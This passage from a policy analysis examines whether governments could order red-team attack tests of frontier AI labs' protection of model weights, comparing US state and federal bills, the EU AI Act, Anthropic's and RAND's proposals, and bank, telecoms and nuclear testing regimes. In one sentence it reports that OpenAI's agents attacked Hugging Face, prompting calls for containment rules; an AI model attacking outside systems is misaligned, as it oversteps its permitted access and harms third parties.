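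California's law requires a lab to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the lab's measures against them. It doesn't require the lab to let anyone test its defences, and it doesn't set a level of security for labs to reach. In its findings, the California Legislature (2025) states that it intends "to create more transparency", which is roughly what the law does.

A lab must follow the framework it publishes. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties from labs that break the law, as the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, explains. The risk of penalties also gives labs a reason to promise less. A company that promised to keep out foreign states could break the law by failing, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "reasonable protections".

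SB 53 also requires labs to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as an incident when it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly used it to speed up its own research, the lab would apparently have no duty to tell California, even if it knew about the theft. A regulator relying on these reports to learn how often weights are stolen would therefore miss some of the most important cases.

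New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers will have to publish frameworks that explain their cybersecurity practices, among other things, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Labs' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027.

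Unlike California's law, RAISE creates an AI office inside a financial regulator, New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department will oversee large AI developers, including those outside finance, and will be able to write rules for them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

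The department already requires the financial firms it supervises to carry out penetration tests, so it would be a natural candidate for testing labs. But it is doubtful that RAISE would let it order an attack on a lab. A rule has to stay within the law it implements, and RAISE is mainly about what labs publish and report. A lab that objected to the test could reasonably challenge it in court.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This helps explain why the states chose to require labs to publish safety frameworks. Leading labs were already doing this, so the requirement added little to their burden. An attack test ordered by a regulator would be a new burden, and its supporters couldn't point to existing industry practice.

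### The EU's duty to have adequate security

The EU AI Act goes further than either state by requiring developers to protect their models as well as describe how they do it. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces it through its AI Office, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine providers from 2 August 2026.

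Article 55 doesn't define "adequate" security or specify which attackers a lab has to withstand. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop the most sophisticated state attackers, so if the article required that, no lab could lawfully offer its best models in the EU. The standard is therefore presumably lower, but it could be anything from keeping out ordinary criminals to resisting most state operations.

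In July 2025 the Commission released a Code of Practice as a voluntary way for labs to show compliance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under its chapter on safety and security, labs should protect a model throughout its life against unauthorised release, access and theft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter covers physical security and insiders as well as cyber security. A lab that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

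The Commission also wrote DORA's detailed rules for banks, which specify the minimum length of an attack, the number of scenarios and the experience testers must have. The EU requires AI labs to be secure and has a voluntary code for them, but it has no procedure in which an authority orders an attack on a lab's working systems. The Commission can therefore question a lab's account of its security without learning whether the defences work.

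### The voluntary American tests

The United States has no comparable federal duty. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between labs and federal agencies. The order explicitly ruled out requiring labs to get a licence before releasing a model, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

One result was a framework for cybersecurity tests, which the White House finished by its August deadline. Before a lab releases a model widely, these tests measure how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They don't examine the lab's own cybersecurity, unlike threat-led tests, in which people attack the organisation that holds the model.

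The two kinds of test could still be useful together. A model that is very good at hacking is more dangerous if stolen, so a government could require stronger protection for the weights of models that score above a certain level. The White House framework doesn't do this. A lab can also decline to take part, probably with less to fear than a British bank that refused a CBEST test.

### The FRONTIER Act

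The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's duties grow with the size of the lab. A "large" frontier developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

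The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure nonpublic weights. California's law is similar, but under the bill a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill's wording seems to allow requirements that only list topics to cover, in which case the duty would still be one of publication. It also seems to allow a minimum level of protection for weights, which would amount to a federal security standard.

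Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could see unredacted documents, question staff and examine systems, and the lab couldn't make payment depend on the result. But the auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own framework, so a lab that promised little could pass easily.

Very large developers would also face a second kind of reviewer, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the framework and the lab's risk management are good enough, and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, making it harder for the lab to get a finding softened before the government saw it.

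The lab would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the reviewer would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the lab had made its repairs or to follow up a theft of weights. As written, this follow-up is stronger than CBEST's, in which supervisors rely largely on what the bank tells them.

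None of this is an attack test, because the reviewers ask for access and the lab grants it, so the lab knows who they are and what they want to see. The bill has no secret phase and no step where an authority approves the targets of an attack.

The bill contains some of the legal powers needed to require an attack test. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and a reviewer could subcontract part of the work to specialists, who could presumably include a red team. An ambitious official might use these powers to make an attack part of every assessment. But the bill defines an assessment as a "review" of a lab's framework, practices and risk management, and a lab could argue that this doesn't include an attempt to steal its model.

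The lab would choose and pay its reviewer, as banks choose and pay their testers. To discourage leniency, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. A reviewer could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the lab then failed to make. This gives reviewers an incentive to be strict, but it works poorly for secret thefts because nobody would know that the reviewer had been wrong.

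The bill would make labs report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if no one was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. Breaking the bill's reporting or audit rules could cost a lab up to $1 million a day.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. This would probably prevent New York's financial regulator from ordering attack tests of labs, even if RAISE allowed them. If Congress passed the bill as written and the Under Secretary then chose undemanding assessments, a state that wanted tougher ones might have no way to require them.

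Even if Congress voted quickly, the reviews would not start soon. If it enacted the same text on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the minimum requirements, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the first reviewer got a licence in January 2028, the very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire a reviewer.

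In late August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a House committee to take up the bill in September. Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

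### Other bills in Congress

Several other proposals are described as "security" or "safety" measures but address problems other than protecting model weights. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A court might decide that a lab had breached this duty by protecting its weights carelessly, but courts usually rule after the harm has happened, and by then nobody could recall the stolen weights.

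In October, members of both parties proposed a House bill on distillation. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance against foreign campaigns to copy American models, and would bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance would do little to protect the weights themselves.

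A House committee advanced a bill in June that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with AI companies, a permanent basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill concerns the office rather than the labs. It could still help the government test labs later, because testing requires staff who understand the labs, and they are easier to hire for an office that the next administration can't simply close.

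Mills also mentions the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, which would make some requirements mandatory.

### Anthropic's proposals

The clearest call for attack tests is in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations for governments published in June. Under the framework, large developers would have to maintain a security programme covering their weights, training systems and internal processes. The programme would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders, and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

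Anthropic also wants the law to require regular red teaming and penetration testing. The tests would cover weights, secret know-how, training infrastructure and insider threats. The lab would then tell the agency which categories of weakness the testers had found and how much progress it had made in fixing them.

This would be a considerable step beyond current law, since a lab could no longer skip testing or keep quiet about the results. But the lab would still run the test, choosing the testers, the targets and presumably the date. The agency would receive categories of findings instead of the testers' own reports, so it would learn far less than British regulators do from a CBEST. For example, a lab could report "two weaknesses in access control, both repaired" without revealing that one of them had let the testers reach the weights.

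Anthropic goes further, recommending that as the field matures, governments support trials of penetration tests and red teaming "run by, or jointly with, government agencies". A test run by an agency would be even more independent than CBEST, where the bank hires the testers. Anthropic's security recommendations don't mention CBEST or TIBER-EU, and they don't specify who would order such a trial, whether a lab could refuse, or whether its defenders would know about it.

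Some of Anthropic's other proposals, made for the evaluators who assess a model's risks, would also suit attack tests. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer, Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, perhaps assign them to developers at random. Assigning red teams at random would remove much of the incentive to please the client that CBEST and the EU rules leave in place.

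Anthropic would benefit from rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors, or that would prevent stricter ones. But the proposal would expose Anthropic's weaknesses to a regulator, which is some evidence that the company is sincere.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a shorter version of the same case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that labs must have strong security standards for their weights, should conduct regular red teaming and penetration tests, and should work with the government against major attackers. He would model AI regulation on aviation, where a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft.

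*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation under five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None mentions protecting model weights, though testing and auditing could include it. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and Amodei says a recent White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

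An embedded evaluator could be a very good reviewer. Somebody who spends months inside a lab might notice that staff routinely ignore a rule about copying weights, which an annual auditor could miss. But the evaluator would observe staff, not test the lab's defences by attacking them, and someone chosen for expertise in AI risks may know little about network security. Each evaluator is also one more insider whom a foreign state could try to recruit. Anthropic's June framework would address part of this risk by requiring outsiders with sensitive access to models to maintain their own security.

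### RAND and the draft SL5 standard

RAND recommended attack tests before any of these proposals. In its 2024 report on model weights, it urged labs to bring in advanced outside red teams that reasonably simulate the relevant attackers. Threat-led tests are based on a similar idea, but RAND addressed its advice to the labs, so a lab that follows it decides how hard the test will be and who sees the result.

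The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard that labs could be required to meet. It has a clear advantage over the EU's term "adequate" because it specifies the attackers a lab should be able to stop, the most capable states. A reviewer could check whether a lab had put the required measures in place, and a red team could try to get past them. The draft is not binding unless a law, a regulator or a government contract requires labs to follow it.

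A standard and an attack test would also make each other more useful. Without a standard, there would be no agreed level of attacker for the red team to imitate, and the lab could dismiss a captured flag by saying that it had never claimed to stop anyone so capable. A test is needed to find out whether the measures a standard requires work together. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary write the minimum requirements and set the methods of assessment, so the same official could in principle adopt a standard for weights and try to have red teams test labs against it.

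## Could a similar test of an AI lab be credible?

A test of an AI lab is credible if its result would change what an informed outsider, such as a minister or a regulator, believes about the lab's ability to resist an attack by a state. The outsider would already know the public evidence, including the December 2026 report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Even a test with a realistic attack isn't credible if this person would hold the same opinion whether or not the testers reached the weights.

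### What a result could change

Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a state could steal a lab's weights with a small team in a few months, and a 95% chance that it could do so with its best people and years of work. The table shows what the outsider should believe after a test. The numbers are invented. For each type of attacker, "average" testers succeed at half of the labs that the attacker could steal from, and "excellent" testers succeed at 90% of them. Neither succeeds at a lab that could keep that attacker out.

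| Could this attacker steal the weights? | Before the test | Testers succeed | Average testers fail | Excellent testers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small state team, in a few months | 50% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| A state's best people, over years | 95% | 100% | 90% | 66% |

Either result is strong evidence about whether the small team could succeed. For the state's best people, a success by the testers raises the outsider's estimate by only five percentage points, and a failure by average testers lowers it by only five. Real testers probably succeed at far fewer than half of the labs that the most capable states could steal from, so their failures would be even weaker evidence. The test could therefore be good evidence about cheap state operations but nearly worthless for judging the most expensive ones.

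The outsider also has to trust the people who ran the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, sorts audits into four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level typically spend a few weeks on one AI system with limited non-public information. Auditors at the highest level verify continuously, look for signs that the company is actively deceiving them, and can give what the proposal calls "treaty-grade" confirmation. Bank tests fall in between, because regulators have safeguards against a firm rigging its test but depend on the firm for much of what they know. A lab's own government might accept that level of assurance, but a rival government deciding whether to rely on an AI treaty probably wouldn't.

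### Britain's telecoms tests

Regulators test telecoms companies in this way, as well as banks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, runs a scheme called TBEST. According to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* (2023), TBEST simulates a well-resourced attack by a state or a large criminal group to see how well a company can detect, contain and respond to it. Ofcom works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the scheme and follows up on the repairs.

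TBEST is voluntary, but Ofcom also has an explicit legal power to order tests. The Bank of England doesn't cite such a power for CBEST. Under section 105O of the Communications Act, Ofcom can make a company carry out a specified test or arrange for somebody else to do it. The test may risk causing a security breach, a loss or damage to property, as long as it uses techniques that a real attacker might be expected to use. Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* suggests that companies that regularly volunteer for TBEST may be less likely to face a compulsory test. The draft went out for consultation on 12 May 2026, according to Conventus Law's *UK revised telecoms security guidance*.

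This arrangement is clever because a company that dislikes the voluntary test has to consider that the alternative could be worse. It is also largely untried. Ofcom's *Security report for the period October 2022-October 2024* (2024) states that Ofcom ordered no assessments or tests under these powers in its first two years. Ofcom's next report (2026) doesn't list these powers among those it used, though Ofcom plans more inspections and targeted testing.

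TBEST shows that the method can work outside finance, in an industry where foreign states are among the main attackers, but not that the tests keep those states out. In a report, Ofcom names Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group that spied on targets in 80 countries, as the key threat to British telecoms in the year to September 2025. Ofcom also learned from discussions with the major companies that some needed to get better at hunting for intruders. The report doesn't mention TBEST, so readers can't tell whether companies that had taken a test did better than the others.

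Telecoms companies also have a detailed government code of 258 security measures to follow. Testers who get into a phone network can compare what they found with what the company should have done by then. AI labs have no official code this specific.

### American nuclear exercises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regularly staged mock attacks on commercial nuclear power plants since 1991, according to its *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. These "force-on-force" exercises simulate armed attackers, not hackers, but the NRC still has to decide how strong the mock attacker should be. It does so by defining a "design-basis threat", a set of attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defeat, and revises it when necessary.

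The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. The NRC inspected each plant every three years, normally with two exercises. Inspectors first toured the site, studied its defences and tried out attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote the attack scenarios with technical support from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force with simulated weapons and explosives tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment that a real attack would have damaged the reactor core or spent fuel.

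Two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, also have to prevent the theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. This requirement is the closest parallel to protecting model weights, since in both cases the attacker wants to steal something the owner may never recover.

Unlike CBEST tests, the exercises are graded. Of the 33 that the NRC completed in 2025, it rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, it rated between zero and two a year ineffective. Outsiders can partly interpret these figures because every plant faces an attacker of the same defined strength. When a bank's red team fails, outsiders have to guess how good the team was.

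However, the grade doesn't show whether a plant could stop a stronger attacker. The NRC doesn't reveal how many attackers the defined threat includes or how well armed they are, so outsiders can't tell how closely that threat resembles a state's own forces. A defined threat for AI labs would make results comparable between labs, but passing would likewise show only that a lab could stop the attacker in the definition.

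The guards in a nuclear exercise also know that it is happening. The exercise can still fairly test whether they can stop an armed assault, because a real assault would be obvious, but it is a poor model for the theft of weights, where the main worry is that nobody would notice. A plant's good record against armed attackers does not show that it can stop hackers. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 faults that NRC inspectors recorded at power plants in 2025, although nearly all 61 were of very low significance.

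After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop conducting the exercises at nuclear plants and instead observe a single one that each plant runs itself. The change is part of a wider effort to make inspections more efficient and less burdensome, prompted by a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. Outsiders should trust a test less when the plant organises it, although plants may have become good enough to need less checking. A test of AI labs could change in the same way a few years after its launch.

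### The authority's power and staff

To test AI labs as banks are tested, a regulator needs the legal power to order the test and people who can judge how good the test was. The power is missing, since none of the main AI laws provides for a compulsory attack test. Writing it into law would be fairly easy. The British telecoms law grants such a power in a few lines, and a legislature could give an AI regulator the same power without first deciding how the tests should work.

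Qualified people are harder to find. Gekker and colleagues point out that few specialists understand AI systems, the attacks on them and the relevant attackers, and they consider training more of them a prerequisite for proper security audits. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on protecting AI models from tampering, recommends that US government research programmes open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and offer posts of one or two days a week, because many of the best people won't move east or leave their jobs. A testing authority would need some of the same people, and the labs could presumably pay them more.

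Ofcom's experience of recruiting specialists is mildly encouraging. Members of Parliament worried that it wouldn't be able to hire and keep enough of them for its new security duties. Ofcom finished recruiting in early 2024, a little over a year after the duties began, and later that year it had no particular concerns about staffing. But it called keeping its expertise up to date "a constant management focus". Telecoms engineers may also be easier to find than people who understand both AI and state hacking.

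A testing authority also wouldn't need many staff. If it tested five labs a year and assigned two full-time managers to each test, it would need ten managers, about as many people as the Dutch central bank has on its testing team. They would have to recognise a weak attack plan, but they wouldn't have to carry out the attack. A government that wanted its own staff to attack the labs would need a much larger and more skilled team.

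### Weights in many places

The target of a test is easier to define at a lab than at a bank, because the weights are a definite set of files. But the lab may keep copies with several cloud companies and in several countries. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the worst-protected one.

A lab's regulator might have no authority over the cloud company, and a foreign government might object to testers attacking a data centre on its territory. British telecoms companies have a similar problem with their suppliers, even when the supplier is another telecoms company under the same rules. In such cases, Ofcom found that just under half of the largest companies may not be properly applying the rules on supplier security. Some suppliers refused the necessary oversight, and some buyers trusted their suppliers too much. A lab that needs a cloud company's chips may find it hard to insist on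 a test.

A law on AI labs could also place duties on their suppliers. By contrast, Britain's telecoms rules place none on suppliers as such, so each telecoms company has to negotiate its own oversight of them. Willing suppliers can also take part in a test, as they do at banks.

The lab could also keep its weights in fewer places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining a model to a few sites, such as the data centre that trained it, so that treaty partners can monitor how a country uses it. The same measure would make a test's scope much easier to settle. It would be a serious sacrifice for a model with millions of customers. It should be a much smaller one for an unreleased model that only the lab's own researchers use, and that may be the model a rival state wants most.

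A test that leaves out some locations is still useful, but more so if the testers succeed. If they steal the weights from one data centre, it hardly matters that they weren't allowed into the other four, but if they fail, the outsider has learned only about the one they tested. The authority would therefore need to disclose which locations the test left out, at least to the people who rely on the result.

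### How close testers can come to a state

The claim that testers can imitate a state is the weakest part of the case. Gekker and colleagues think labs can generally hire red teams able to simulate persistent criminal groups and some leading cyber organisations, though often at a high price. They conclude that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. They also warn that weak tests can create false confidence, and that organisations often give their red teams too few resources, forbid too much, or have no way to ensure that the flaws they find are fixed.

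Three of the paper's contributors, including its lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI labs and governments. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. The conflict is a reason for caution about their view that labs need more elite testing, but less of a reason to doubt their statement that no company can fully imitate the most capable states, since Irregular would gain more by claiming it could.

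One option is to use government testers. Gekker and colleagues argue that a government-run red team can do better than a commercial one because it can draw on intelligence about what rival states do. An intelligence agency may know about operations that are not public and has its own experience of breaking into well-defended networks.

Governments already help with such tests in smaller ways. The NCSC works on TBEST, and serving soldiers advise the NRC's inspectors. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US government lead red-team exercises at frontier AI companies, and cites Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Defense Department exercise, as a precedent. Those exercises would focus on tampering with models rather than stealing them, but an attacker has to get inside the lab to do either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says labs may eventually need help from their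 country's intelligence and security agencies to defend against a state. If the agencies will be involved anyway, asking them to test the defences is a smaller step.

Government testers have drawbacks of their own. An agency may be unwilling to use its best methods on a company's network, because the defenders would record them and a foreign spy on the staff might read the records. It might also send a weaker team because its best one is busy abroad. A lab may worry about how the agency will use its knowledge of the lab's weaknesses, particularly if the two have other disputes. If the agency has advised the lab on its defences, it would also be assessing its own advice.

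| | Private red team | Government red team |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of state methods | Mostly from operations that somebody has discovered | Also from secret intelligence and its own operations |
| Main limit on skill | No access to a top state's resources | May hold back its best methods and people |
| Reason to be lenient | Wants the lab's future business | May have helped design the defences |
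| What the lab may fear | Careless or disloyal testers | An agency that keeps its knowledge of how to get in |
| Who may doubt the result | People who distrust testers paid by the lab | Foreign governments and customers |

Another way to narrow the gap is to give testers some of the access and inside knowledge that a top state could have obtained for itself. Gekker and colleagues suggest this to compensate for the shortage of elite testers. Like the leg-ups in bank tests, this help would make a failed attack more informative, though it wouldn't make the testers more skilled.

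States often don't need their best methods. According to Ofcom, Salt Typhoon got into telecoms networks through known weaknesses and old equipment, which a good commercial red team might well have found too. As long as a lab has such faults, a test by ordinary professionals will show roughly what a state would do first. Once the lab has fixed them, a state that wants the weights badly enough will try more expensive methods, which the testers may not be able to reproduce.

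### What AI changes for attackers and testers

RAND measured attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have. AI is making all three less reliable as a guide to what an attacker can do. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) summarises Anthropic's September 2026 report on how attackers misused its models. Individuals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and some completed a break-in within two to three hours. One Chinese-speaking group, in which Anthropic identified two undergraduate students, found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

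The same report describes how a Russian-speaking criminal group targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reported that every attempt failed. Getting access to a model is a much smaller breach than stealing its weights, and Anthropic is reporting its own success, but the case shows that labs already face ambitious attackers who aren't states.

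This makes a test by a small team more relevant than it used to be. If five professionals with good AI tools can break into a lab, a criminal group could too, and many more groups can now match their ability. Riley also notes that none of the intrusions in Anthropic's report relied on a new technique. Attackers used familiar methods faster and on more victims at once, which testers can copy.

AI should also reduce the labour that testing takes. Five testers working for 12 weeks do a little over one person-year of work. RAND's upper limit for a routine operation by a leading state agency is 100 specialists for a year, almost 90 times as much. If AI made each tester ten times as productive, the team would do the equivalent of about 12 person-years, and a state without AI would do only about nine times as much. But states have AI too. If it helps both sides equally, the testers can try many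 more routes in 12 weeks, and the state can still do almost 90 times as much work.

Cheaper testing might help most by letting testers attack labs more often. Gekker and colleagues suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more valuable than occasional ones, and compare this with the NRC's practice of keeping at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. The three-year interval used for banks would be too long for a lab. If a test attack failed in January, that result would be much weaker evidence of the lab's security a year later, when attackers would have better AI tools and the lab would probably be guarding a different model.

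### A copy that nobody can recall

A bank can restore a payment system that testers crash, but nobody could undo the damage if a test caused a lab's weights to leak. The testers might open a route that a real attacker then uses, or store what they learned on a badly protected laptop. A foreign state might also find it easier to bribe a member of the red team than to attack the lab.

As in CBEST, the testers could stop short of taking the file, although they would then learn less about whether the lab would notice a theft. That would deal with the risk that the testers lose the weights, but somebody else could still take advantage of the test. The NRC's solution, which is expensive, is to keep the plant's normal guards on duty and out of the exercise while a second security force fights the mock attackers. An AI lab couldn't easily do the same in a secret test, because the testers want to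 see how its ordinary defenders react. If a real intruder arrived in the same week, those defenders might be busy chasing the red team. The few people who knew about the test might also mistake the intruder for a tester and tell the defenders to stand down.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely a theft is without the test. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state over the next three years, and a test followed by repairs would cut this to 17%. The test would be worthwhile if it had less than a 3% chance of causing a leak itself. These numbers are invented, but a carefully managed test would probably meet that condition at a lab that had serious weaknesses and repaired them. It would be harder to justify at a lab that was already very secure or unlikely to act on the results.

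The British Parliament has already accepted a similar risk for telecoms by allowing Ofcom to order tests that might cause a security breach, even though a failed phone network can stop people from reaching the emergency services. But engineers can usually restore a failed network, while a legislature that wanted to test AI labs would have to decide whether to accept a small chance of permanent harm.

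### Repairs that take years

A report describing a lab's weaknesses could stay dangerous for years, because some of them could take that long to fix, whereas a bank can change an exposed password the same day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed device that would hold a model's weights inside tamper-resistant hardware and never release them to anyone. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing the tamper resistance alone, and think the full device is probably several years from production.

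Testers at banks mostly get in through faults that the bank can fix fairly quickly, which suggests that tests of labs would also find many fixable faults. If they mostly found problems the lab couldn't solve, the case for testing would be weak, because the lab would be left with a list of weaknesses that it had to keep secret. For labs, Gekker and colleagues give the example of deadlines of two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by another test to check the repairs. This second test would improve on CBEST and DORA, neither of which requires the red team to try again. Gekker and colleagues also want criteria for deciding when a problem needs a new design instead of a quick fix.

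Labs could handle slow repairs the way nuclear plants do. When an exercise reveals a significant weakness, the plant takes temporary measures where appropriate, then works on a lasting solution. Similarly, a lab that needed two years to secure one of its data centres could move its most capable model elsewhere in the meantime, though this might be expensive.

Long repair programmes tend to fall behind schedule. Britain's telecoms companies have until March 2028 to finish putting the government's code into practice, and the first deadlines fell in 2024. Ofcom expects about half of the largest companies to miss early deadlines for controlling who can get into their systems, some because they are waiting for a bigger project to solve the problem. Ofcom knows about these delays and can press the companies, whereas a lab that sets its own deadlines can move them without telling anyone.

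The NRC also shows how an authority can be accountable without publishing all its findings. Every year it sends Congress the results of each exercise and any relevant repairs, in a public version and a classified one. The public version shows how many exercises went badly but leaves out details that could help an attacker. A few members of Congress can find out more and ask why a plant hasn't fixed its problems. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar approach to protecting labs' commercial secrets. They would use assessors with security clearance and give different people different amounts of detail, but wouldn't let a lab use confidentiality to keep important systems out of an assessment.

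### Sharing lessons among very few labs

The Bank of England can describe common weaknesses from 13 tests without revealing which bank had which weakness. But if an authority tested four or five labs and announced that one had failed to notice the intruders, journalists and foreign spies would try to work out which one, and they would have a good chance of succeeding.

Ofcom reports on a group not much bigger. Its top tier has only seven companies, and it gives their shortcomings as percentages. When it writes that "just under 50%" of them may be handling a supplier rule badly, it presumably means three of the seven. This tells readers that the problem is common without identifying the companies. Ofcom has also removed some passages from the public version.

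Results from a small group are hard to keep anonymous, though. The NRC combined the 2025 results from the one fuel facility it tested with those from the power plants, so the totals don't directly show how the facility did. But elsewhere in the report, the NRC says that every ineffective exercise led to a "green" finding, and that it doesn't give colours to findings at fuel facilities. A reader can therefore work out that both failures happened at power plants. This did no harm, because it showed only that the fuel facility hadn't failed. But if a report covered five AI labs and gave a few more details, the same kind of reasoning could reveal which lab had a weakness it hadn't yet fixed.

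The labs' security teams would therefore have to share the most useful lessons privately, as some Dutch banks have done. Labs compete fiercely, but they have a common interest in sharing these lessons, especially where they rent computers from the same cloud companies and may have the same weakness. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among their priorities for AI security. A test could still be credible without this sharing, because an authority could learn a lot about each lab even if the labs told each other nothing.

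### Known gaps or new evidence

Sceptics can argue that a test would mostly confirm what everybody knows. Outside reviewers think that leading labs couldn't keep out a capable state, and Anthropic says the same about the most sophisticated states. A red team that reached the weights would demonstrate this dramatically but do little more. The test would also occupy the labs' best security staff for months when they could be fixing problems they already know about. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues lend this view some support. They ranked standards for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but didn't place them among the ten most important priorities.

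Supporters can reply that "a state could get in" is very vague. A government that knows only this doesn't know whether the theft would take three people a month or 300 people two years, whether the lab would notice, or which lab is the weakest. Real incidents don't provide this information either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND earlier counted one or two such thefts, presumably using a looser standard, but even two cases would be far too few to compare labs. A regulator who read the full results of an attack would learn things that no outsider knows now.

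The sceptics have the better argument about whether a lab could stop a state's most expensive operations, since the answer is nearly certain and testers can do little to change it. Informed people disagree about cheaper operations, and a red team is a reasonable stand-in for the attacker, so the supporters' argument is stronger there. These cheaper operations matter a great deal, because a state can mount far more of them and AI is putting them within reach of other groups.

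The balance would change if labs improved. Suppose a lab claimed in 2028 that it had reached SL4, and outsiders thought the claim had an even chance of being true. A test by a strong government team could then change their opinion a lot in either direction. The lab's own description of its defences would give them much less to go on.

The case for testing before then depends on whether the labs are already fixing the gaps they know about. If they are, an early test would distract them, and it would be better to wait until they think they have finished. The ECB takes roughly this approach by reserving its tests for firms with reasonably mature security. If the labs are delaying because security slows their research, waiting until they are ready could mean waiting indefinitely. An early test could then be valuable even if its result surprised nobody, because a lab's managers would find it harder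 to postpone a repair after watching a red team exploit the gap. The public evidence is mixed. Anthropic has delayed training its next model partly to improve security, but it has also narrowed its promises about which thieves its defences should stop.

Proving that the tests worked would be very hard, whoever ran them. Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about a company, and whether companies that score well go on to suffer fewer incidents. Nobody has published a convincing answer even for banks, which far outnumber AI labs. With only a handful of labs and hardly any confirmed thefts, a test would have no track record. An outsider would have to judge it by the skill of its testers, the completeness of its scope and the independence of the people in charge.
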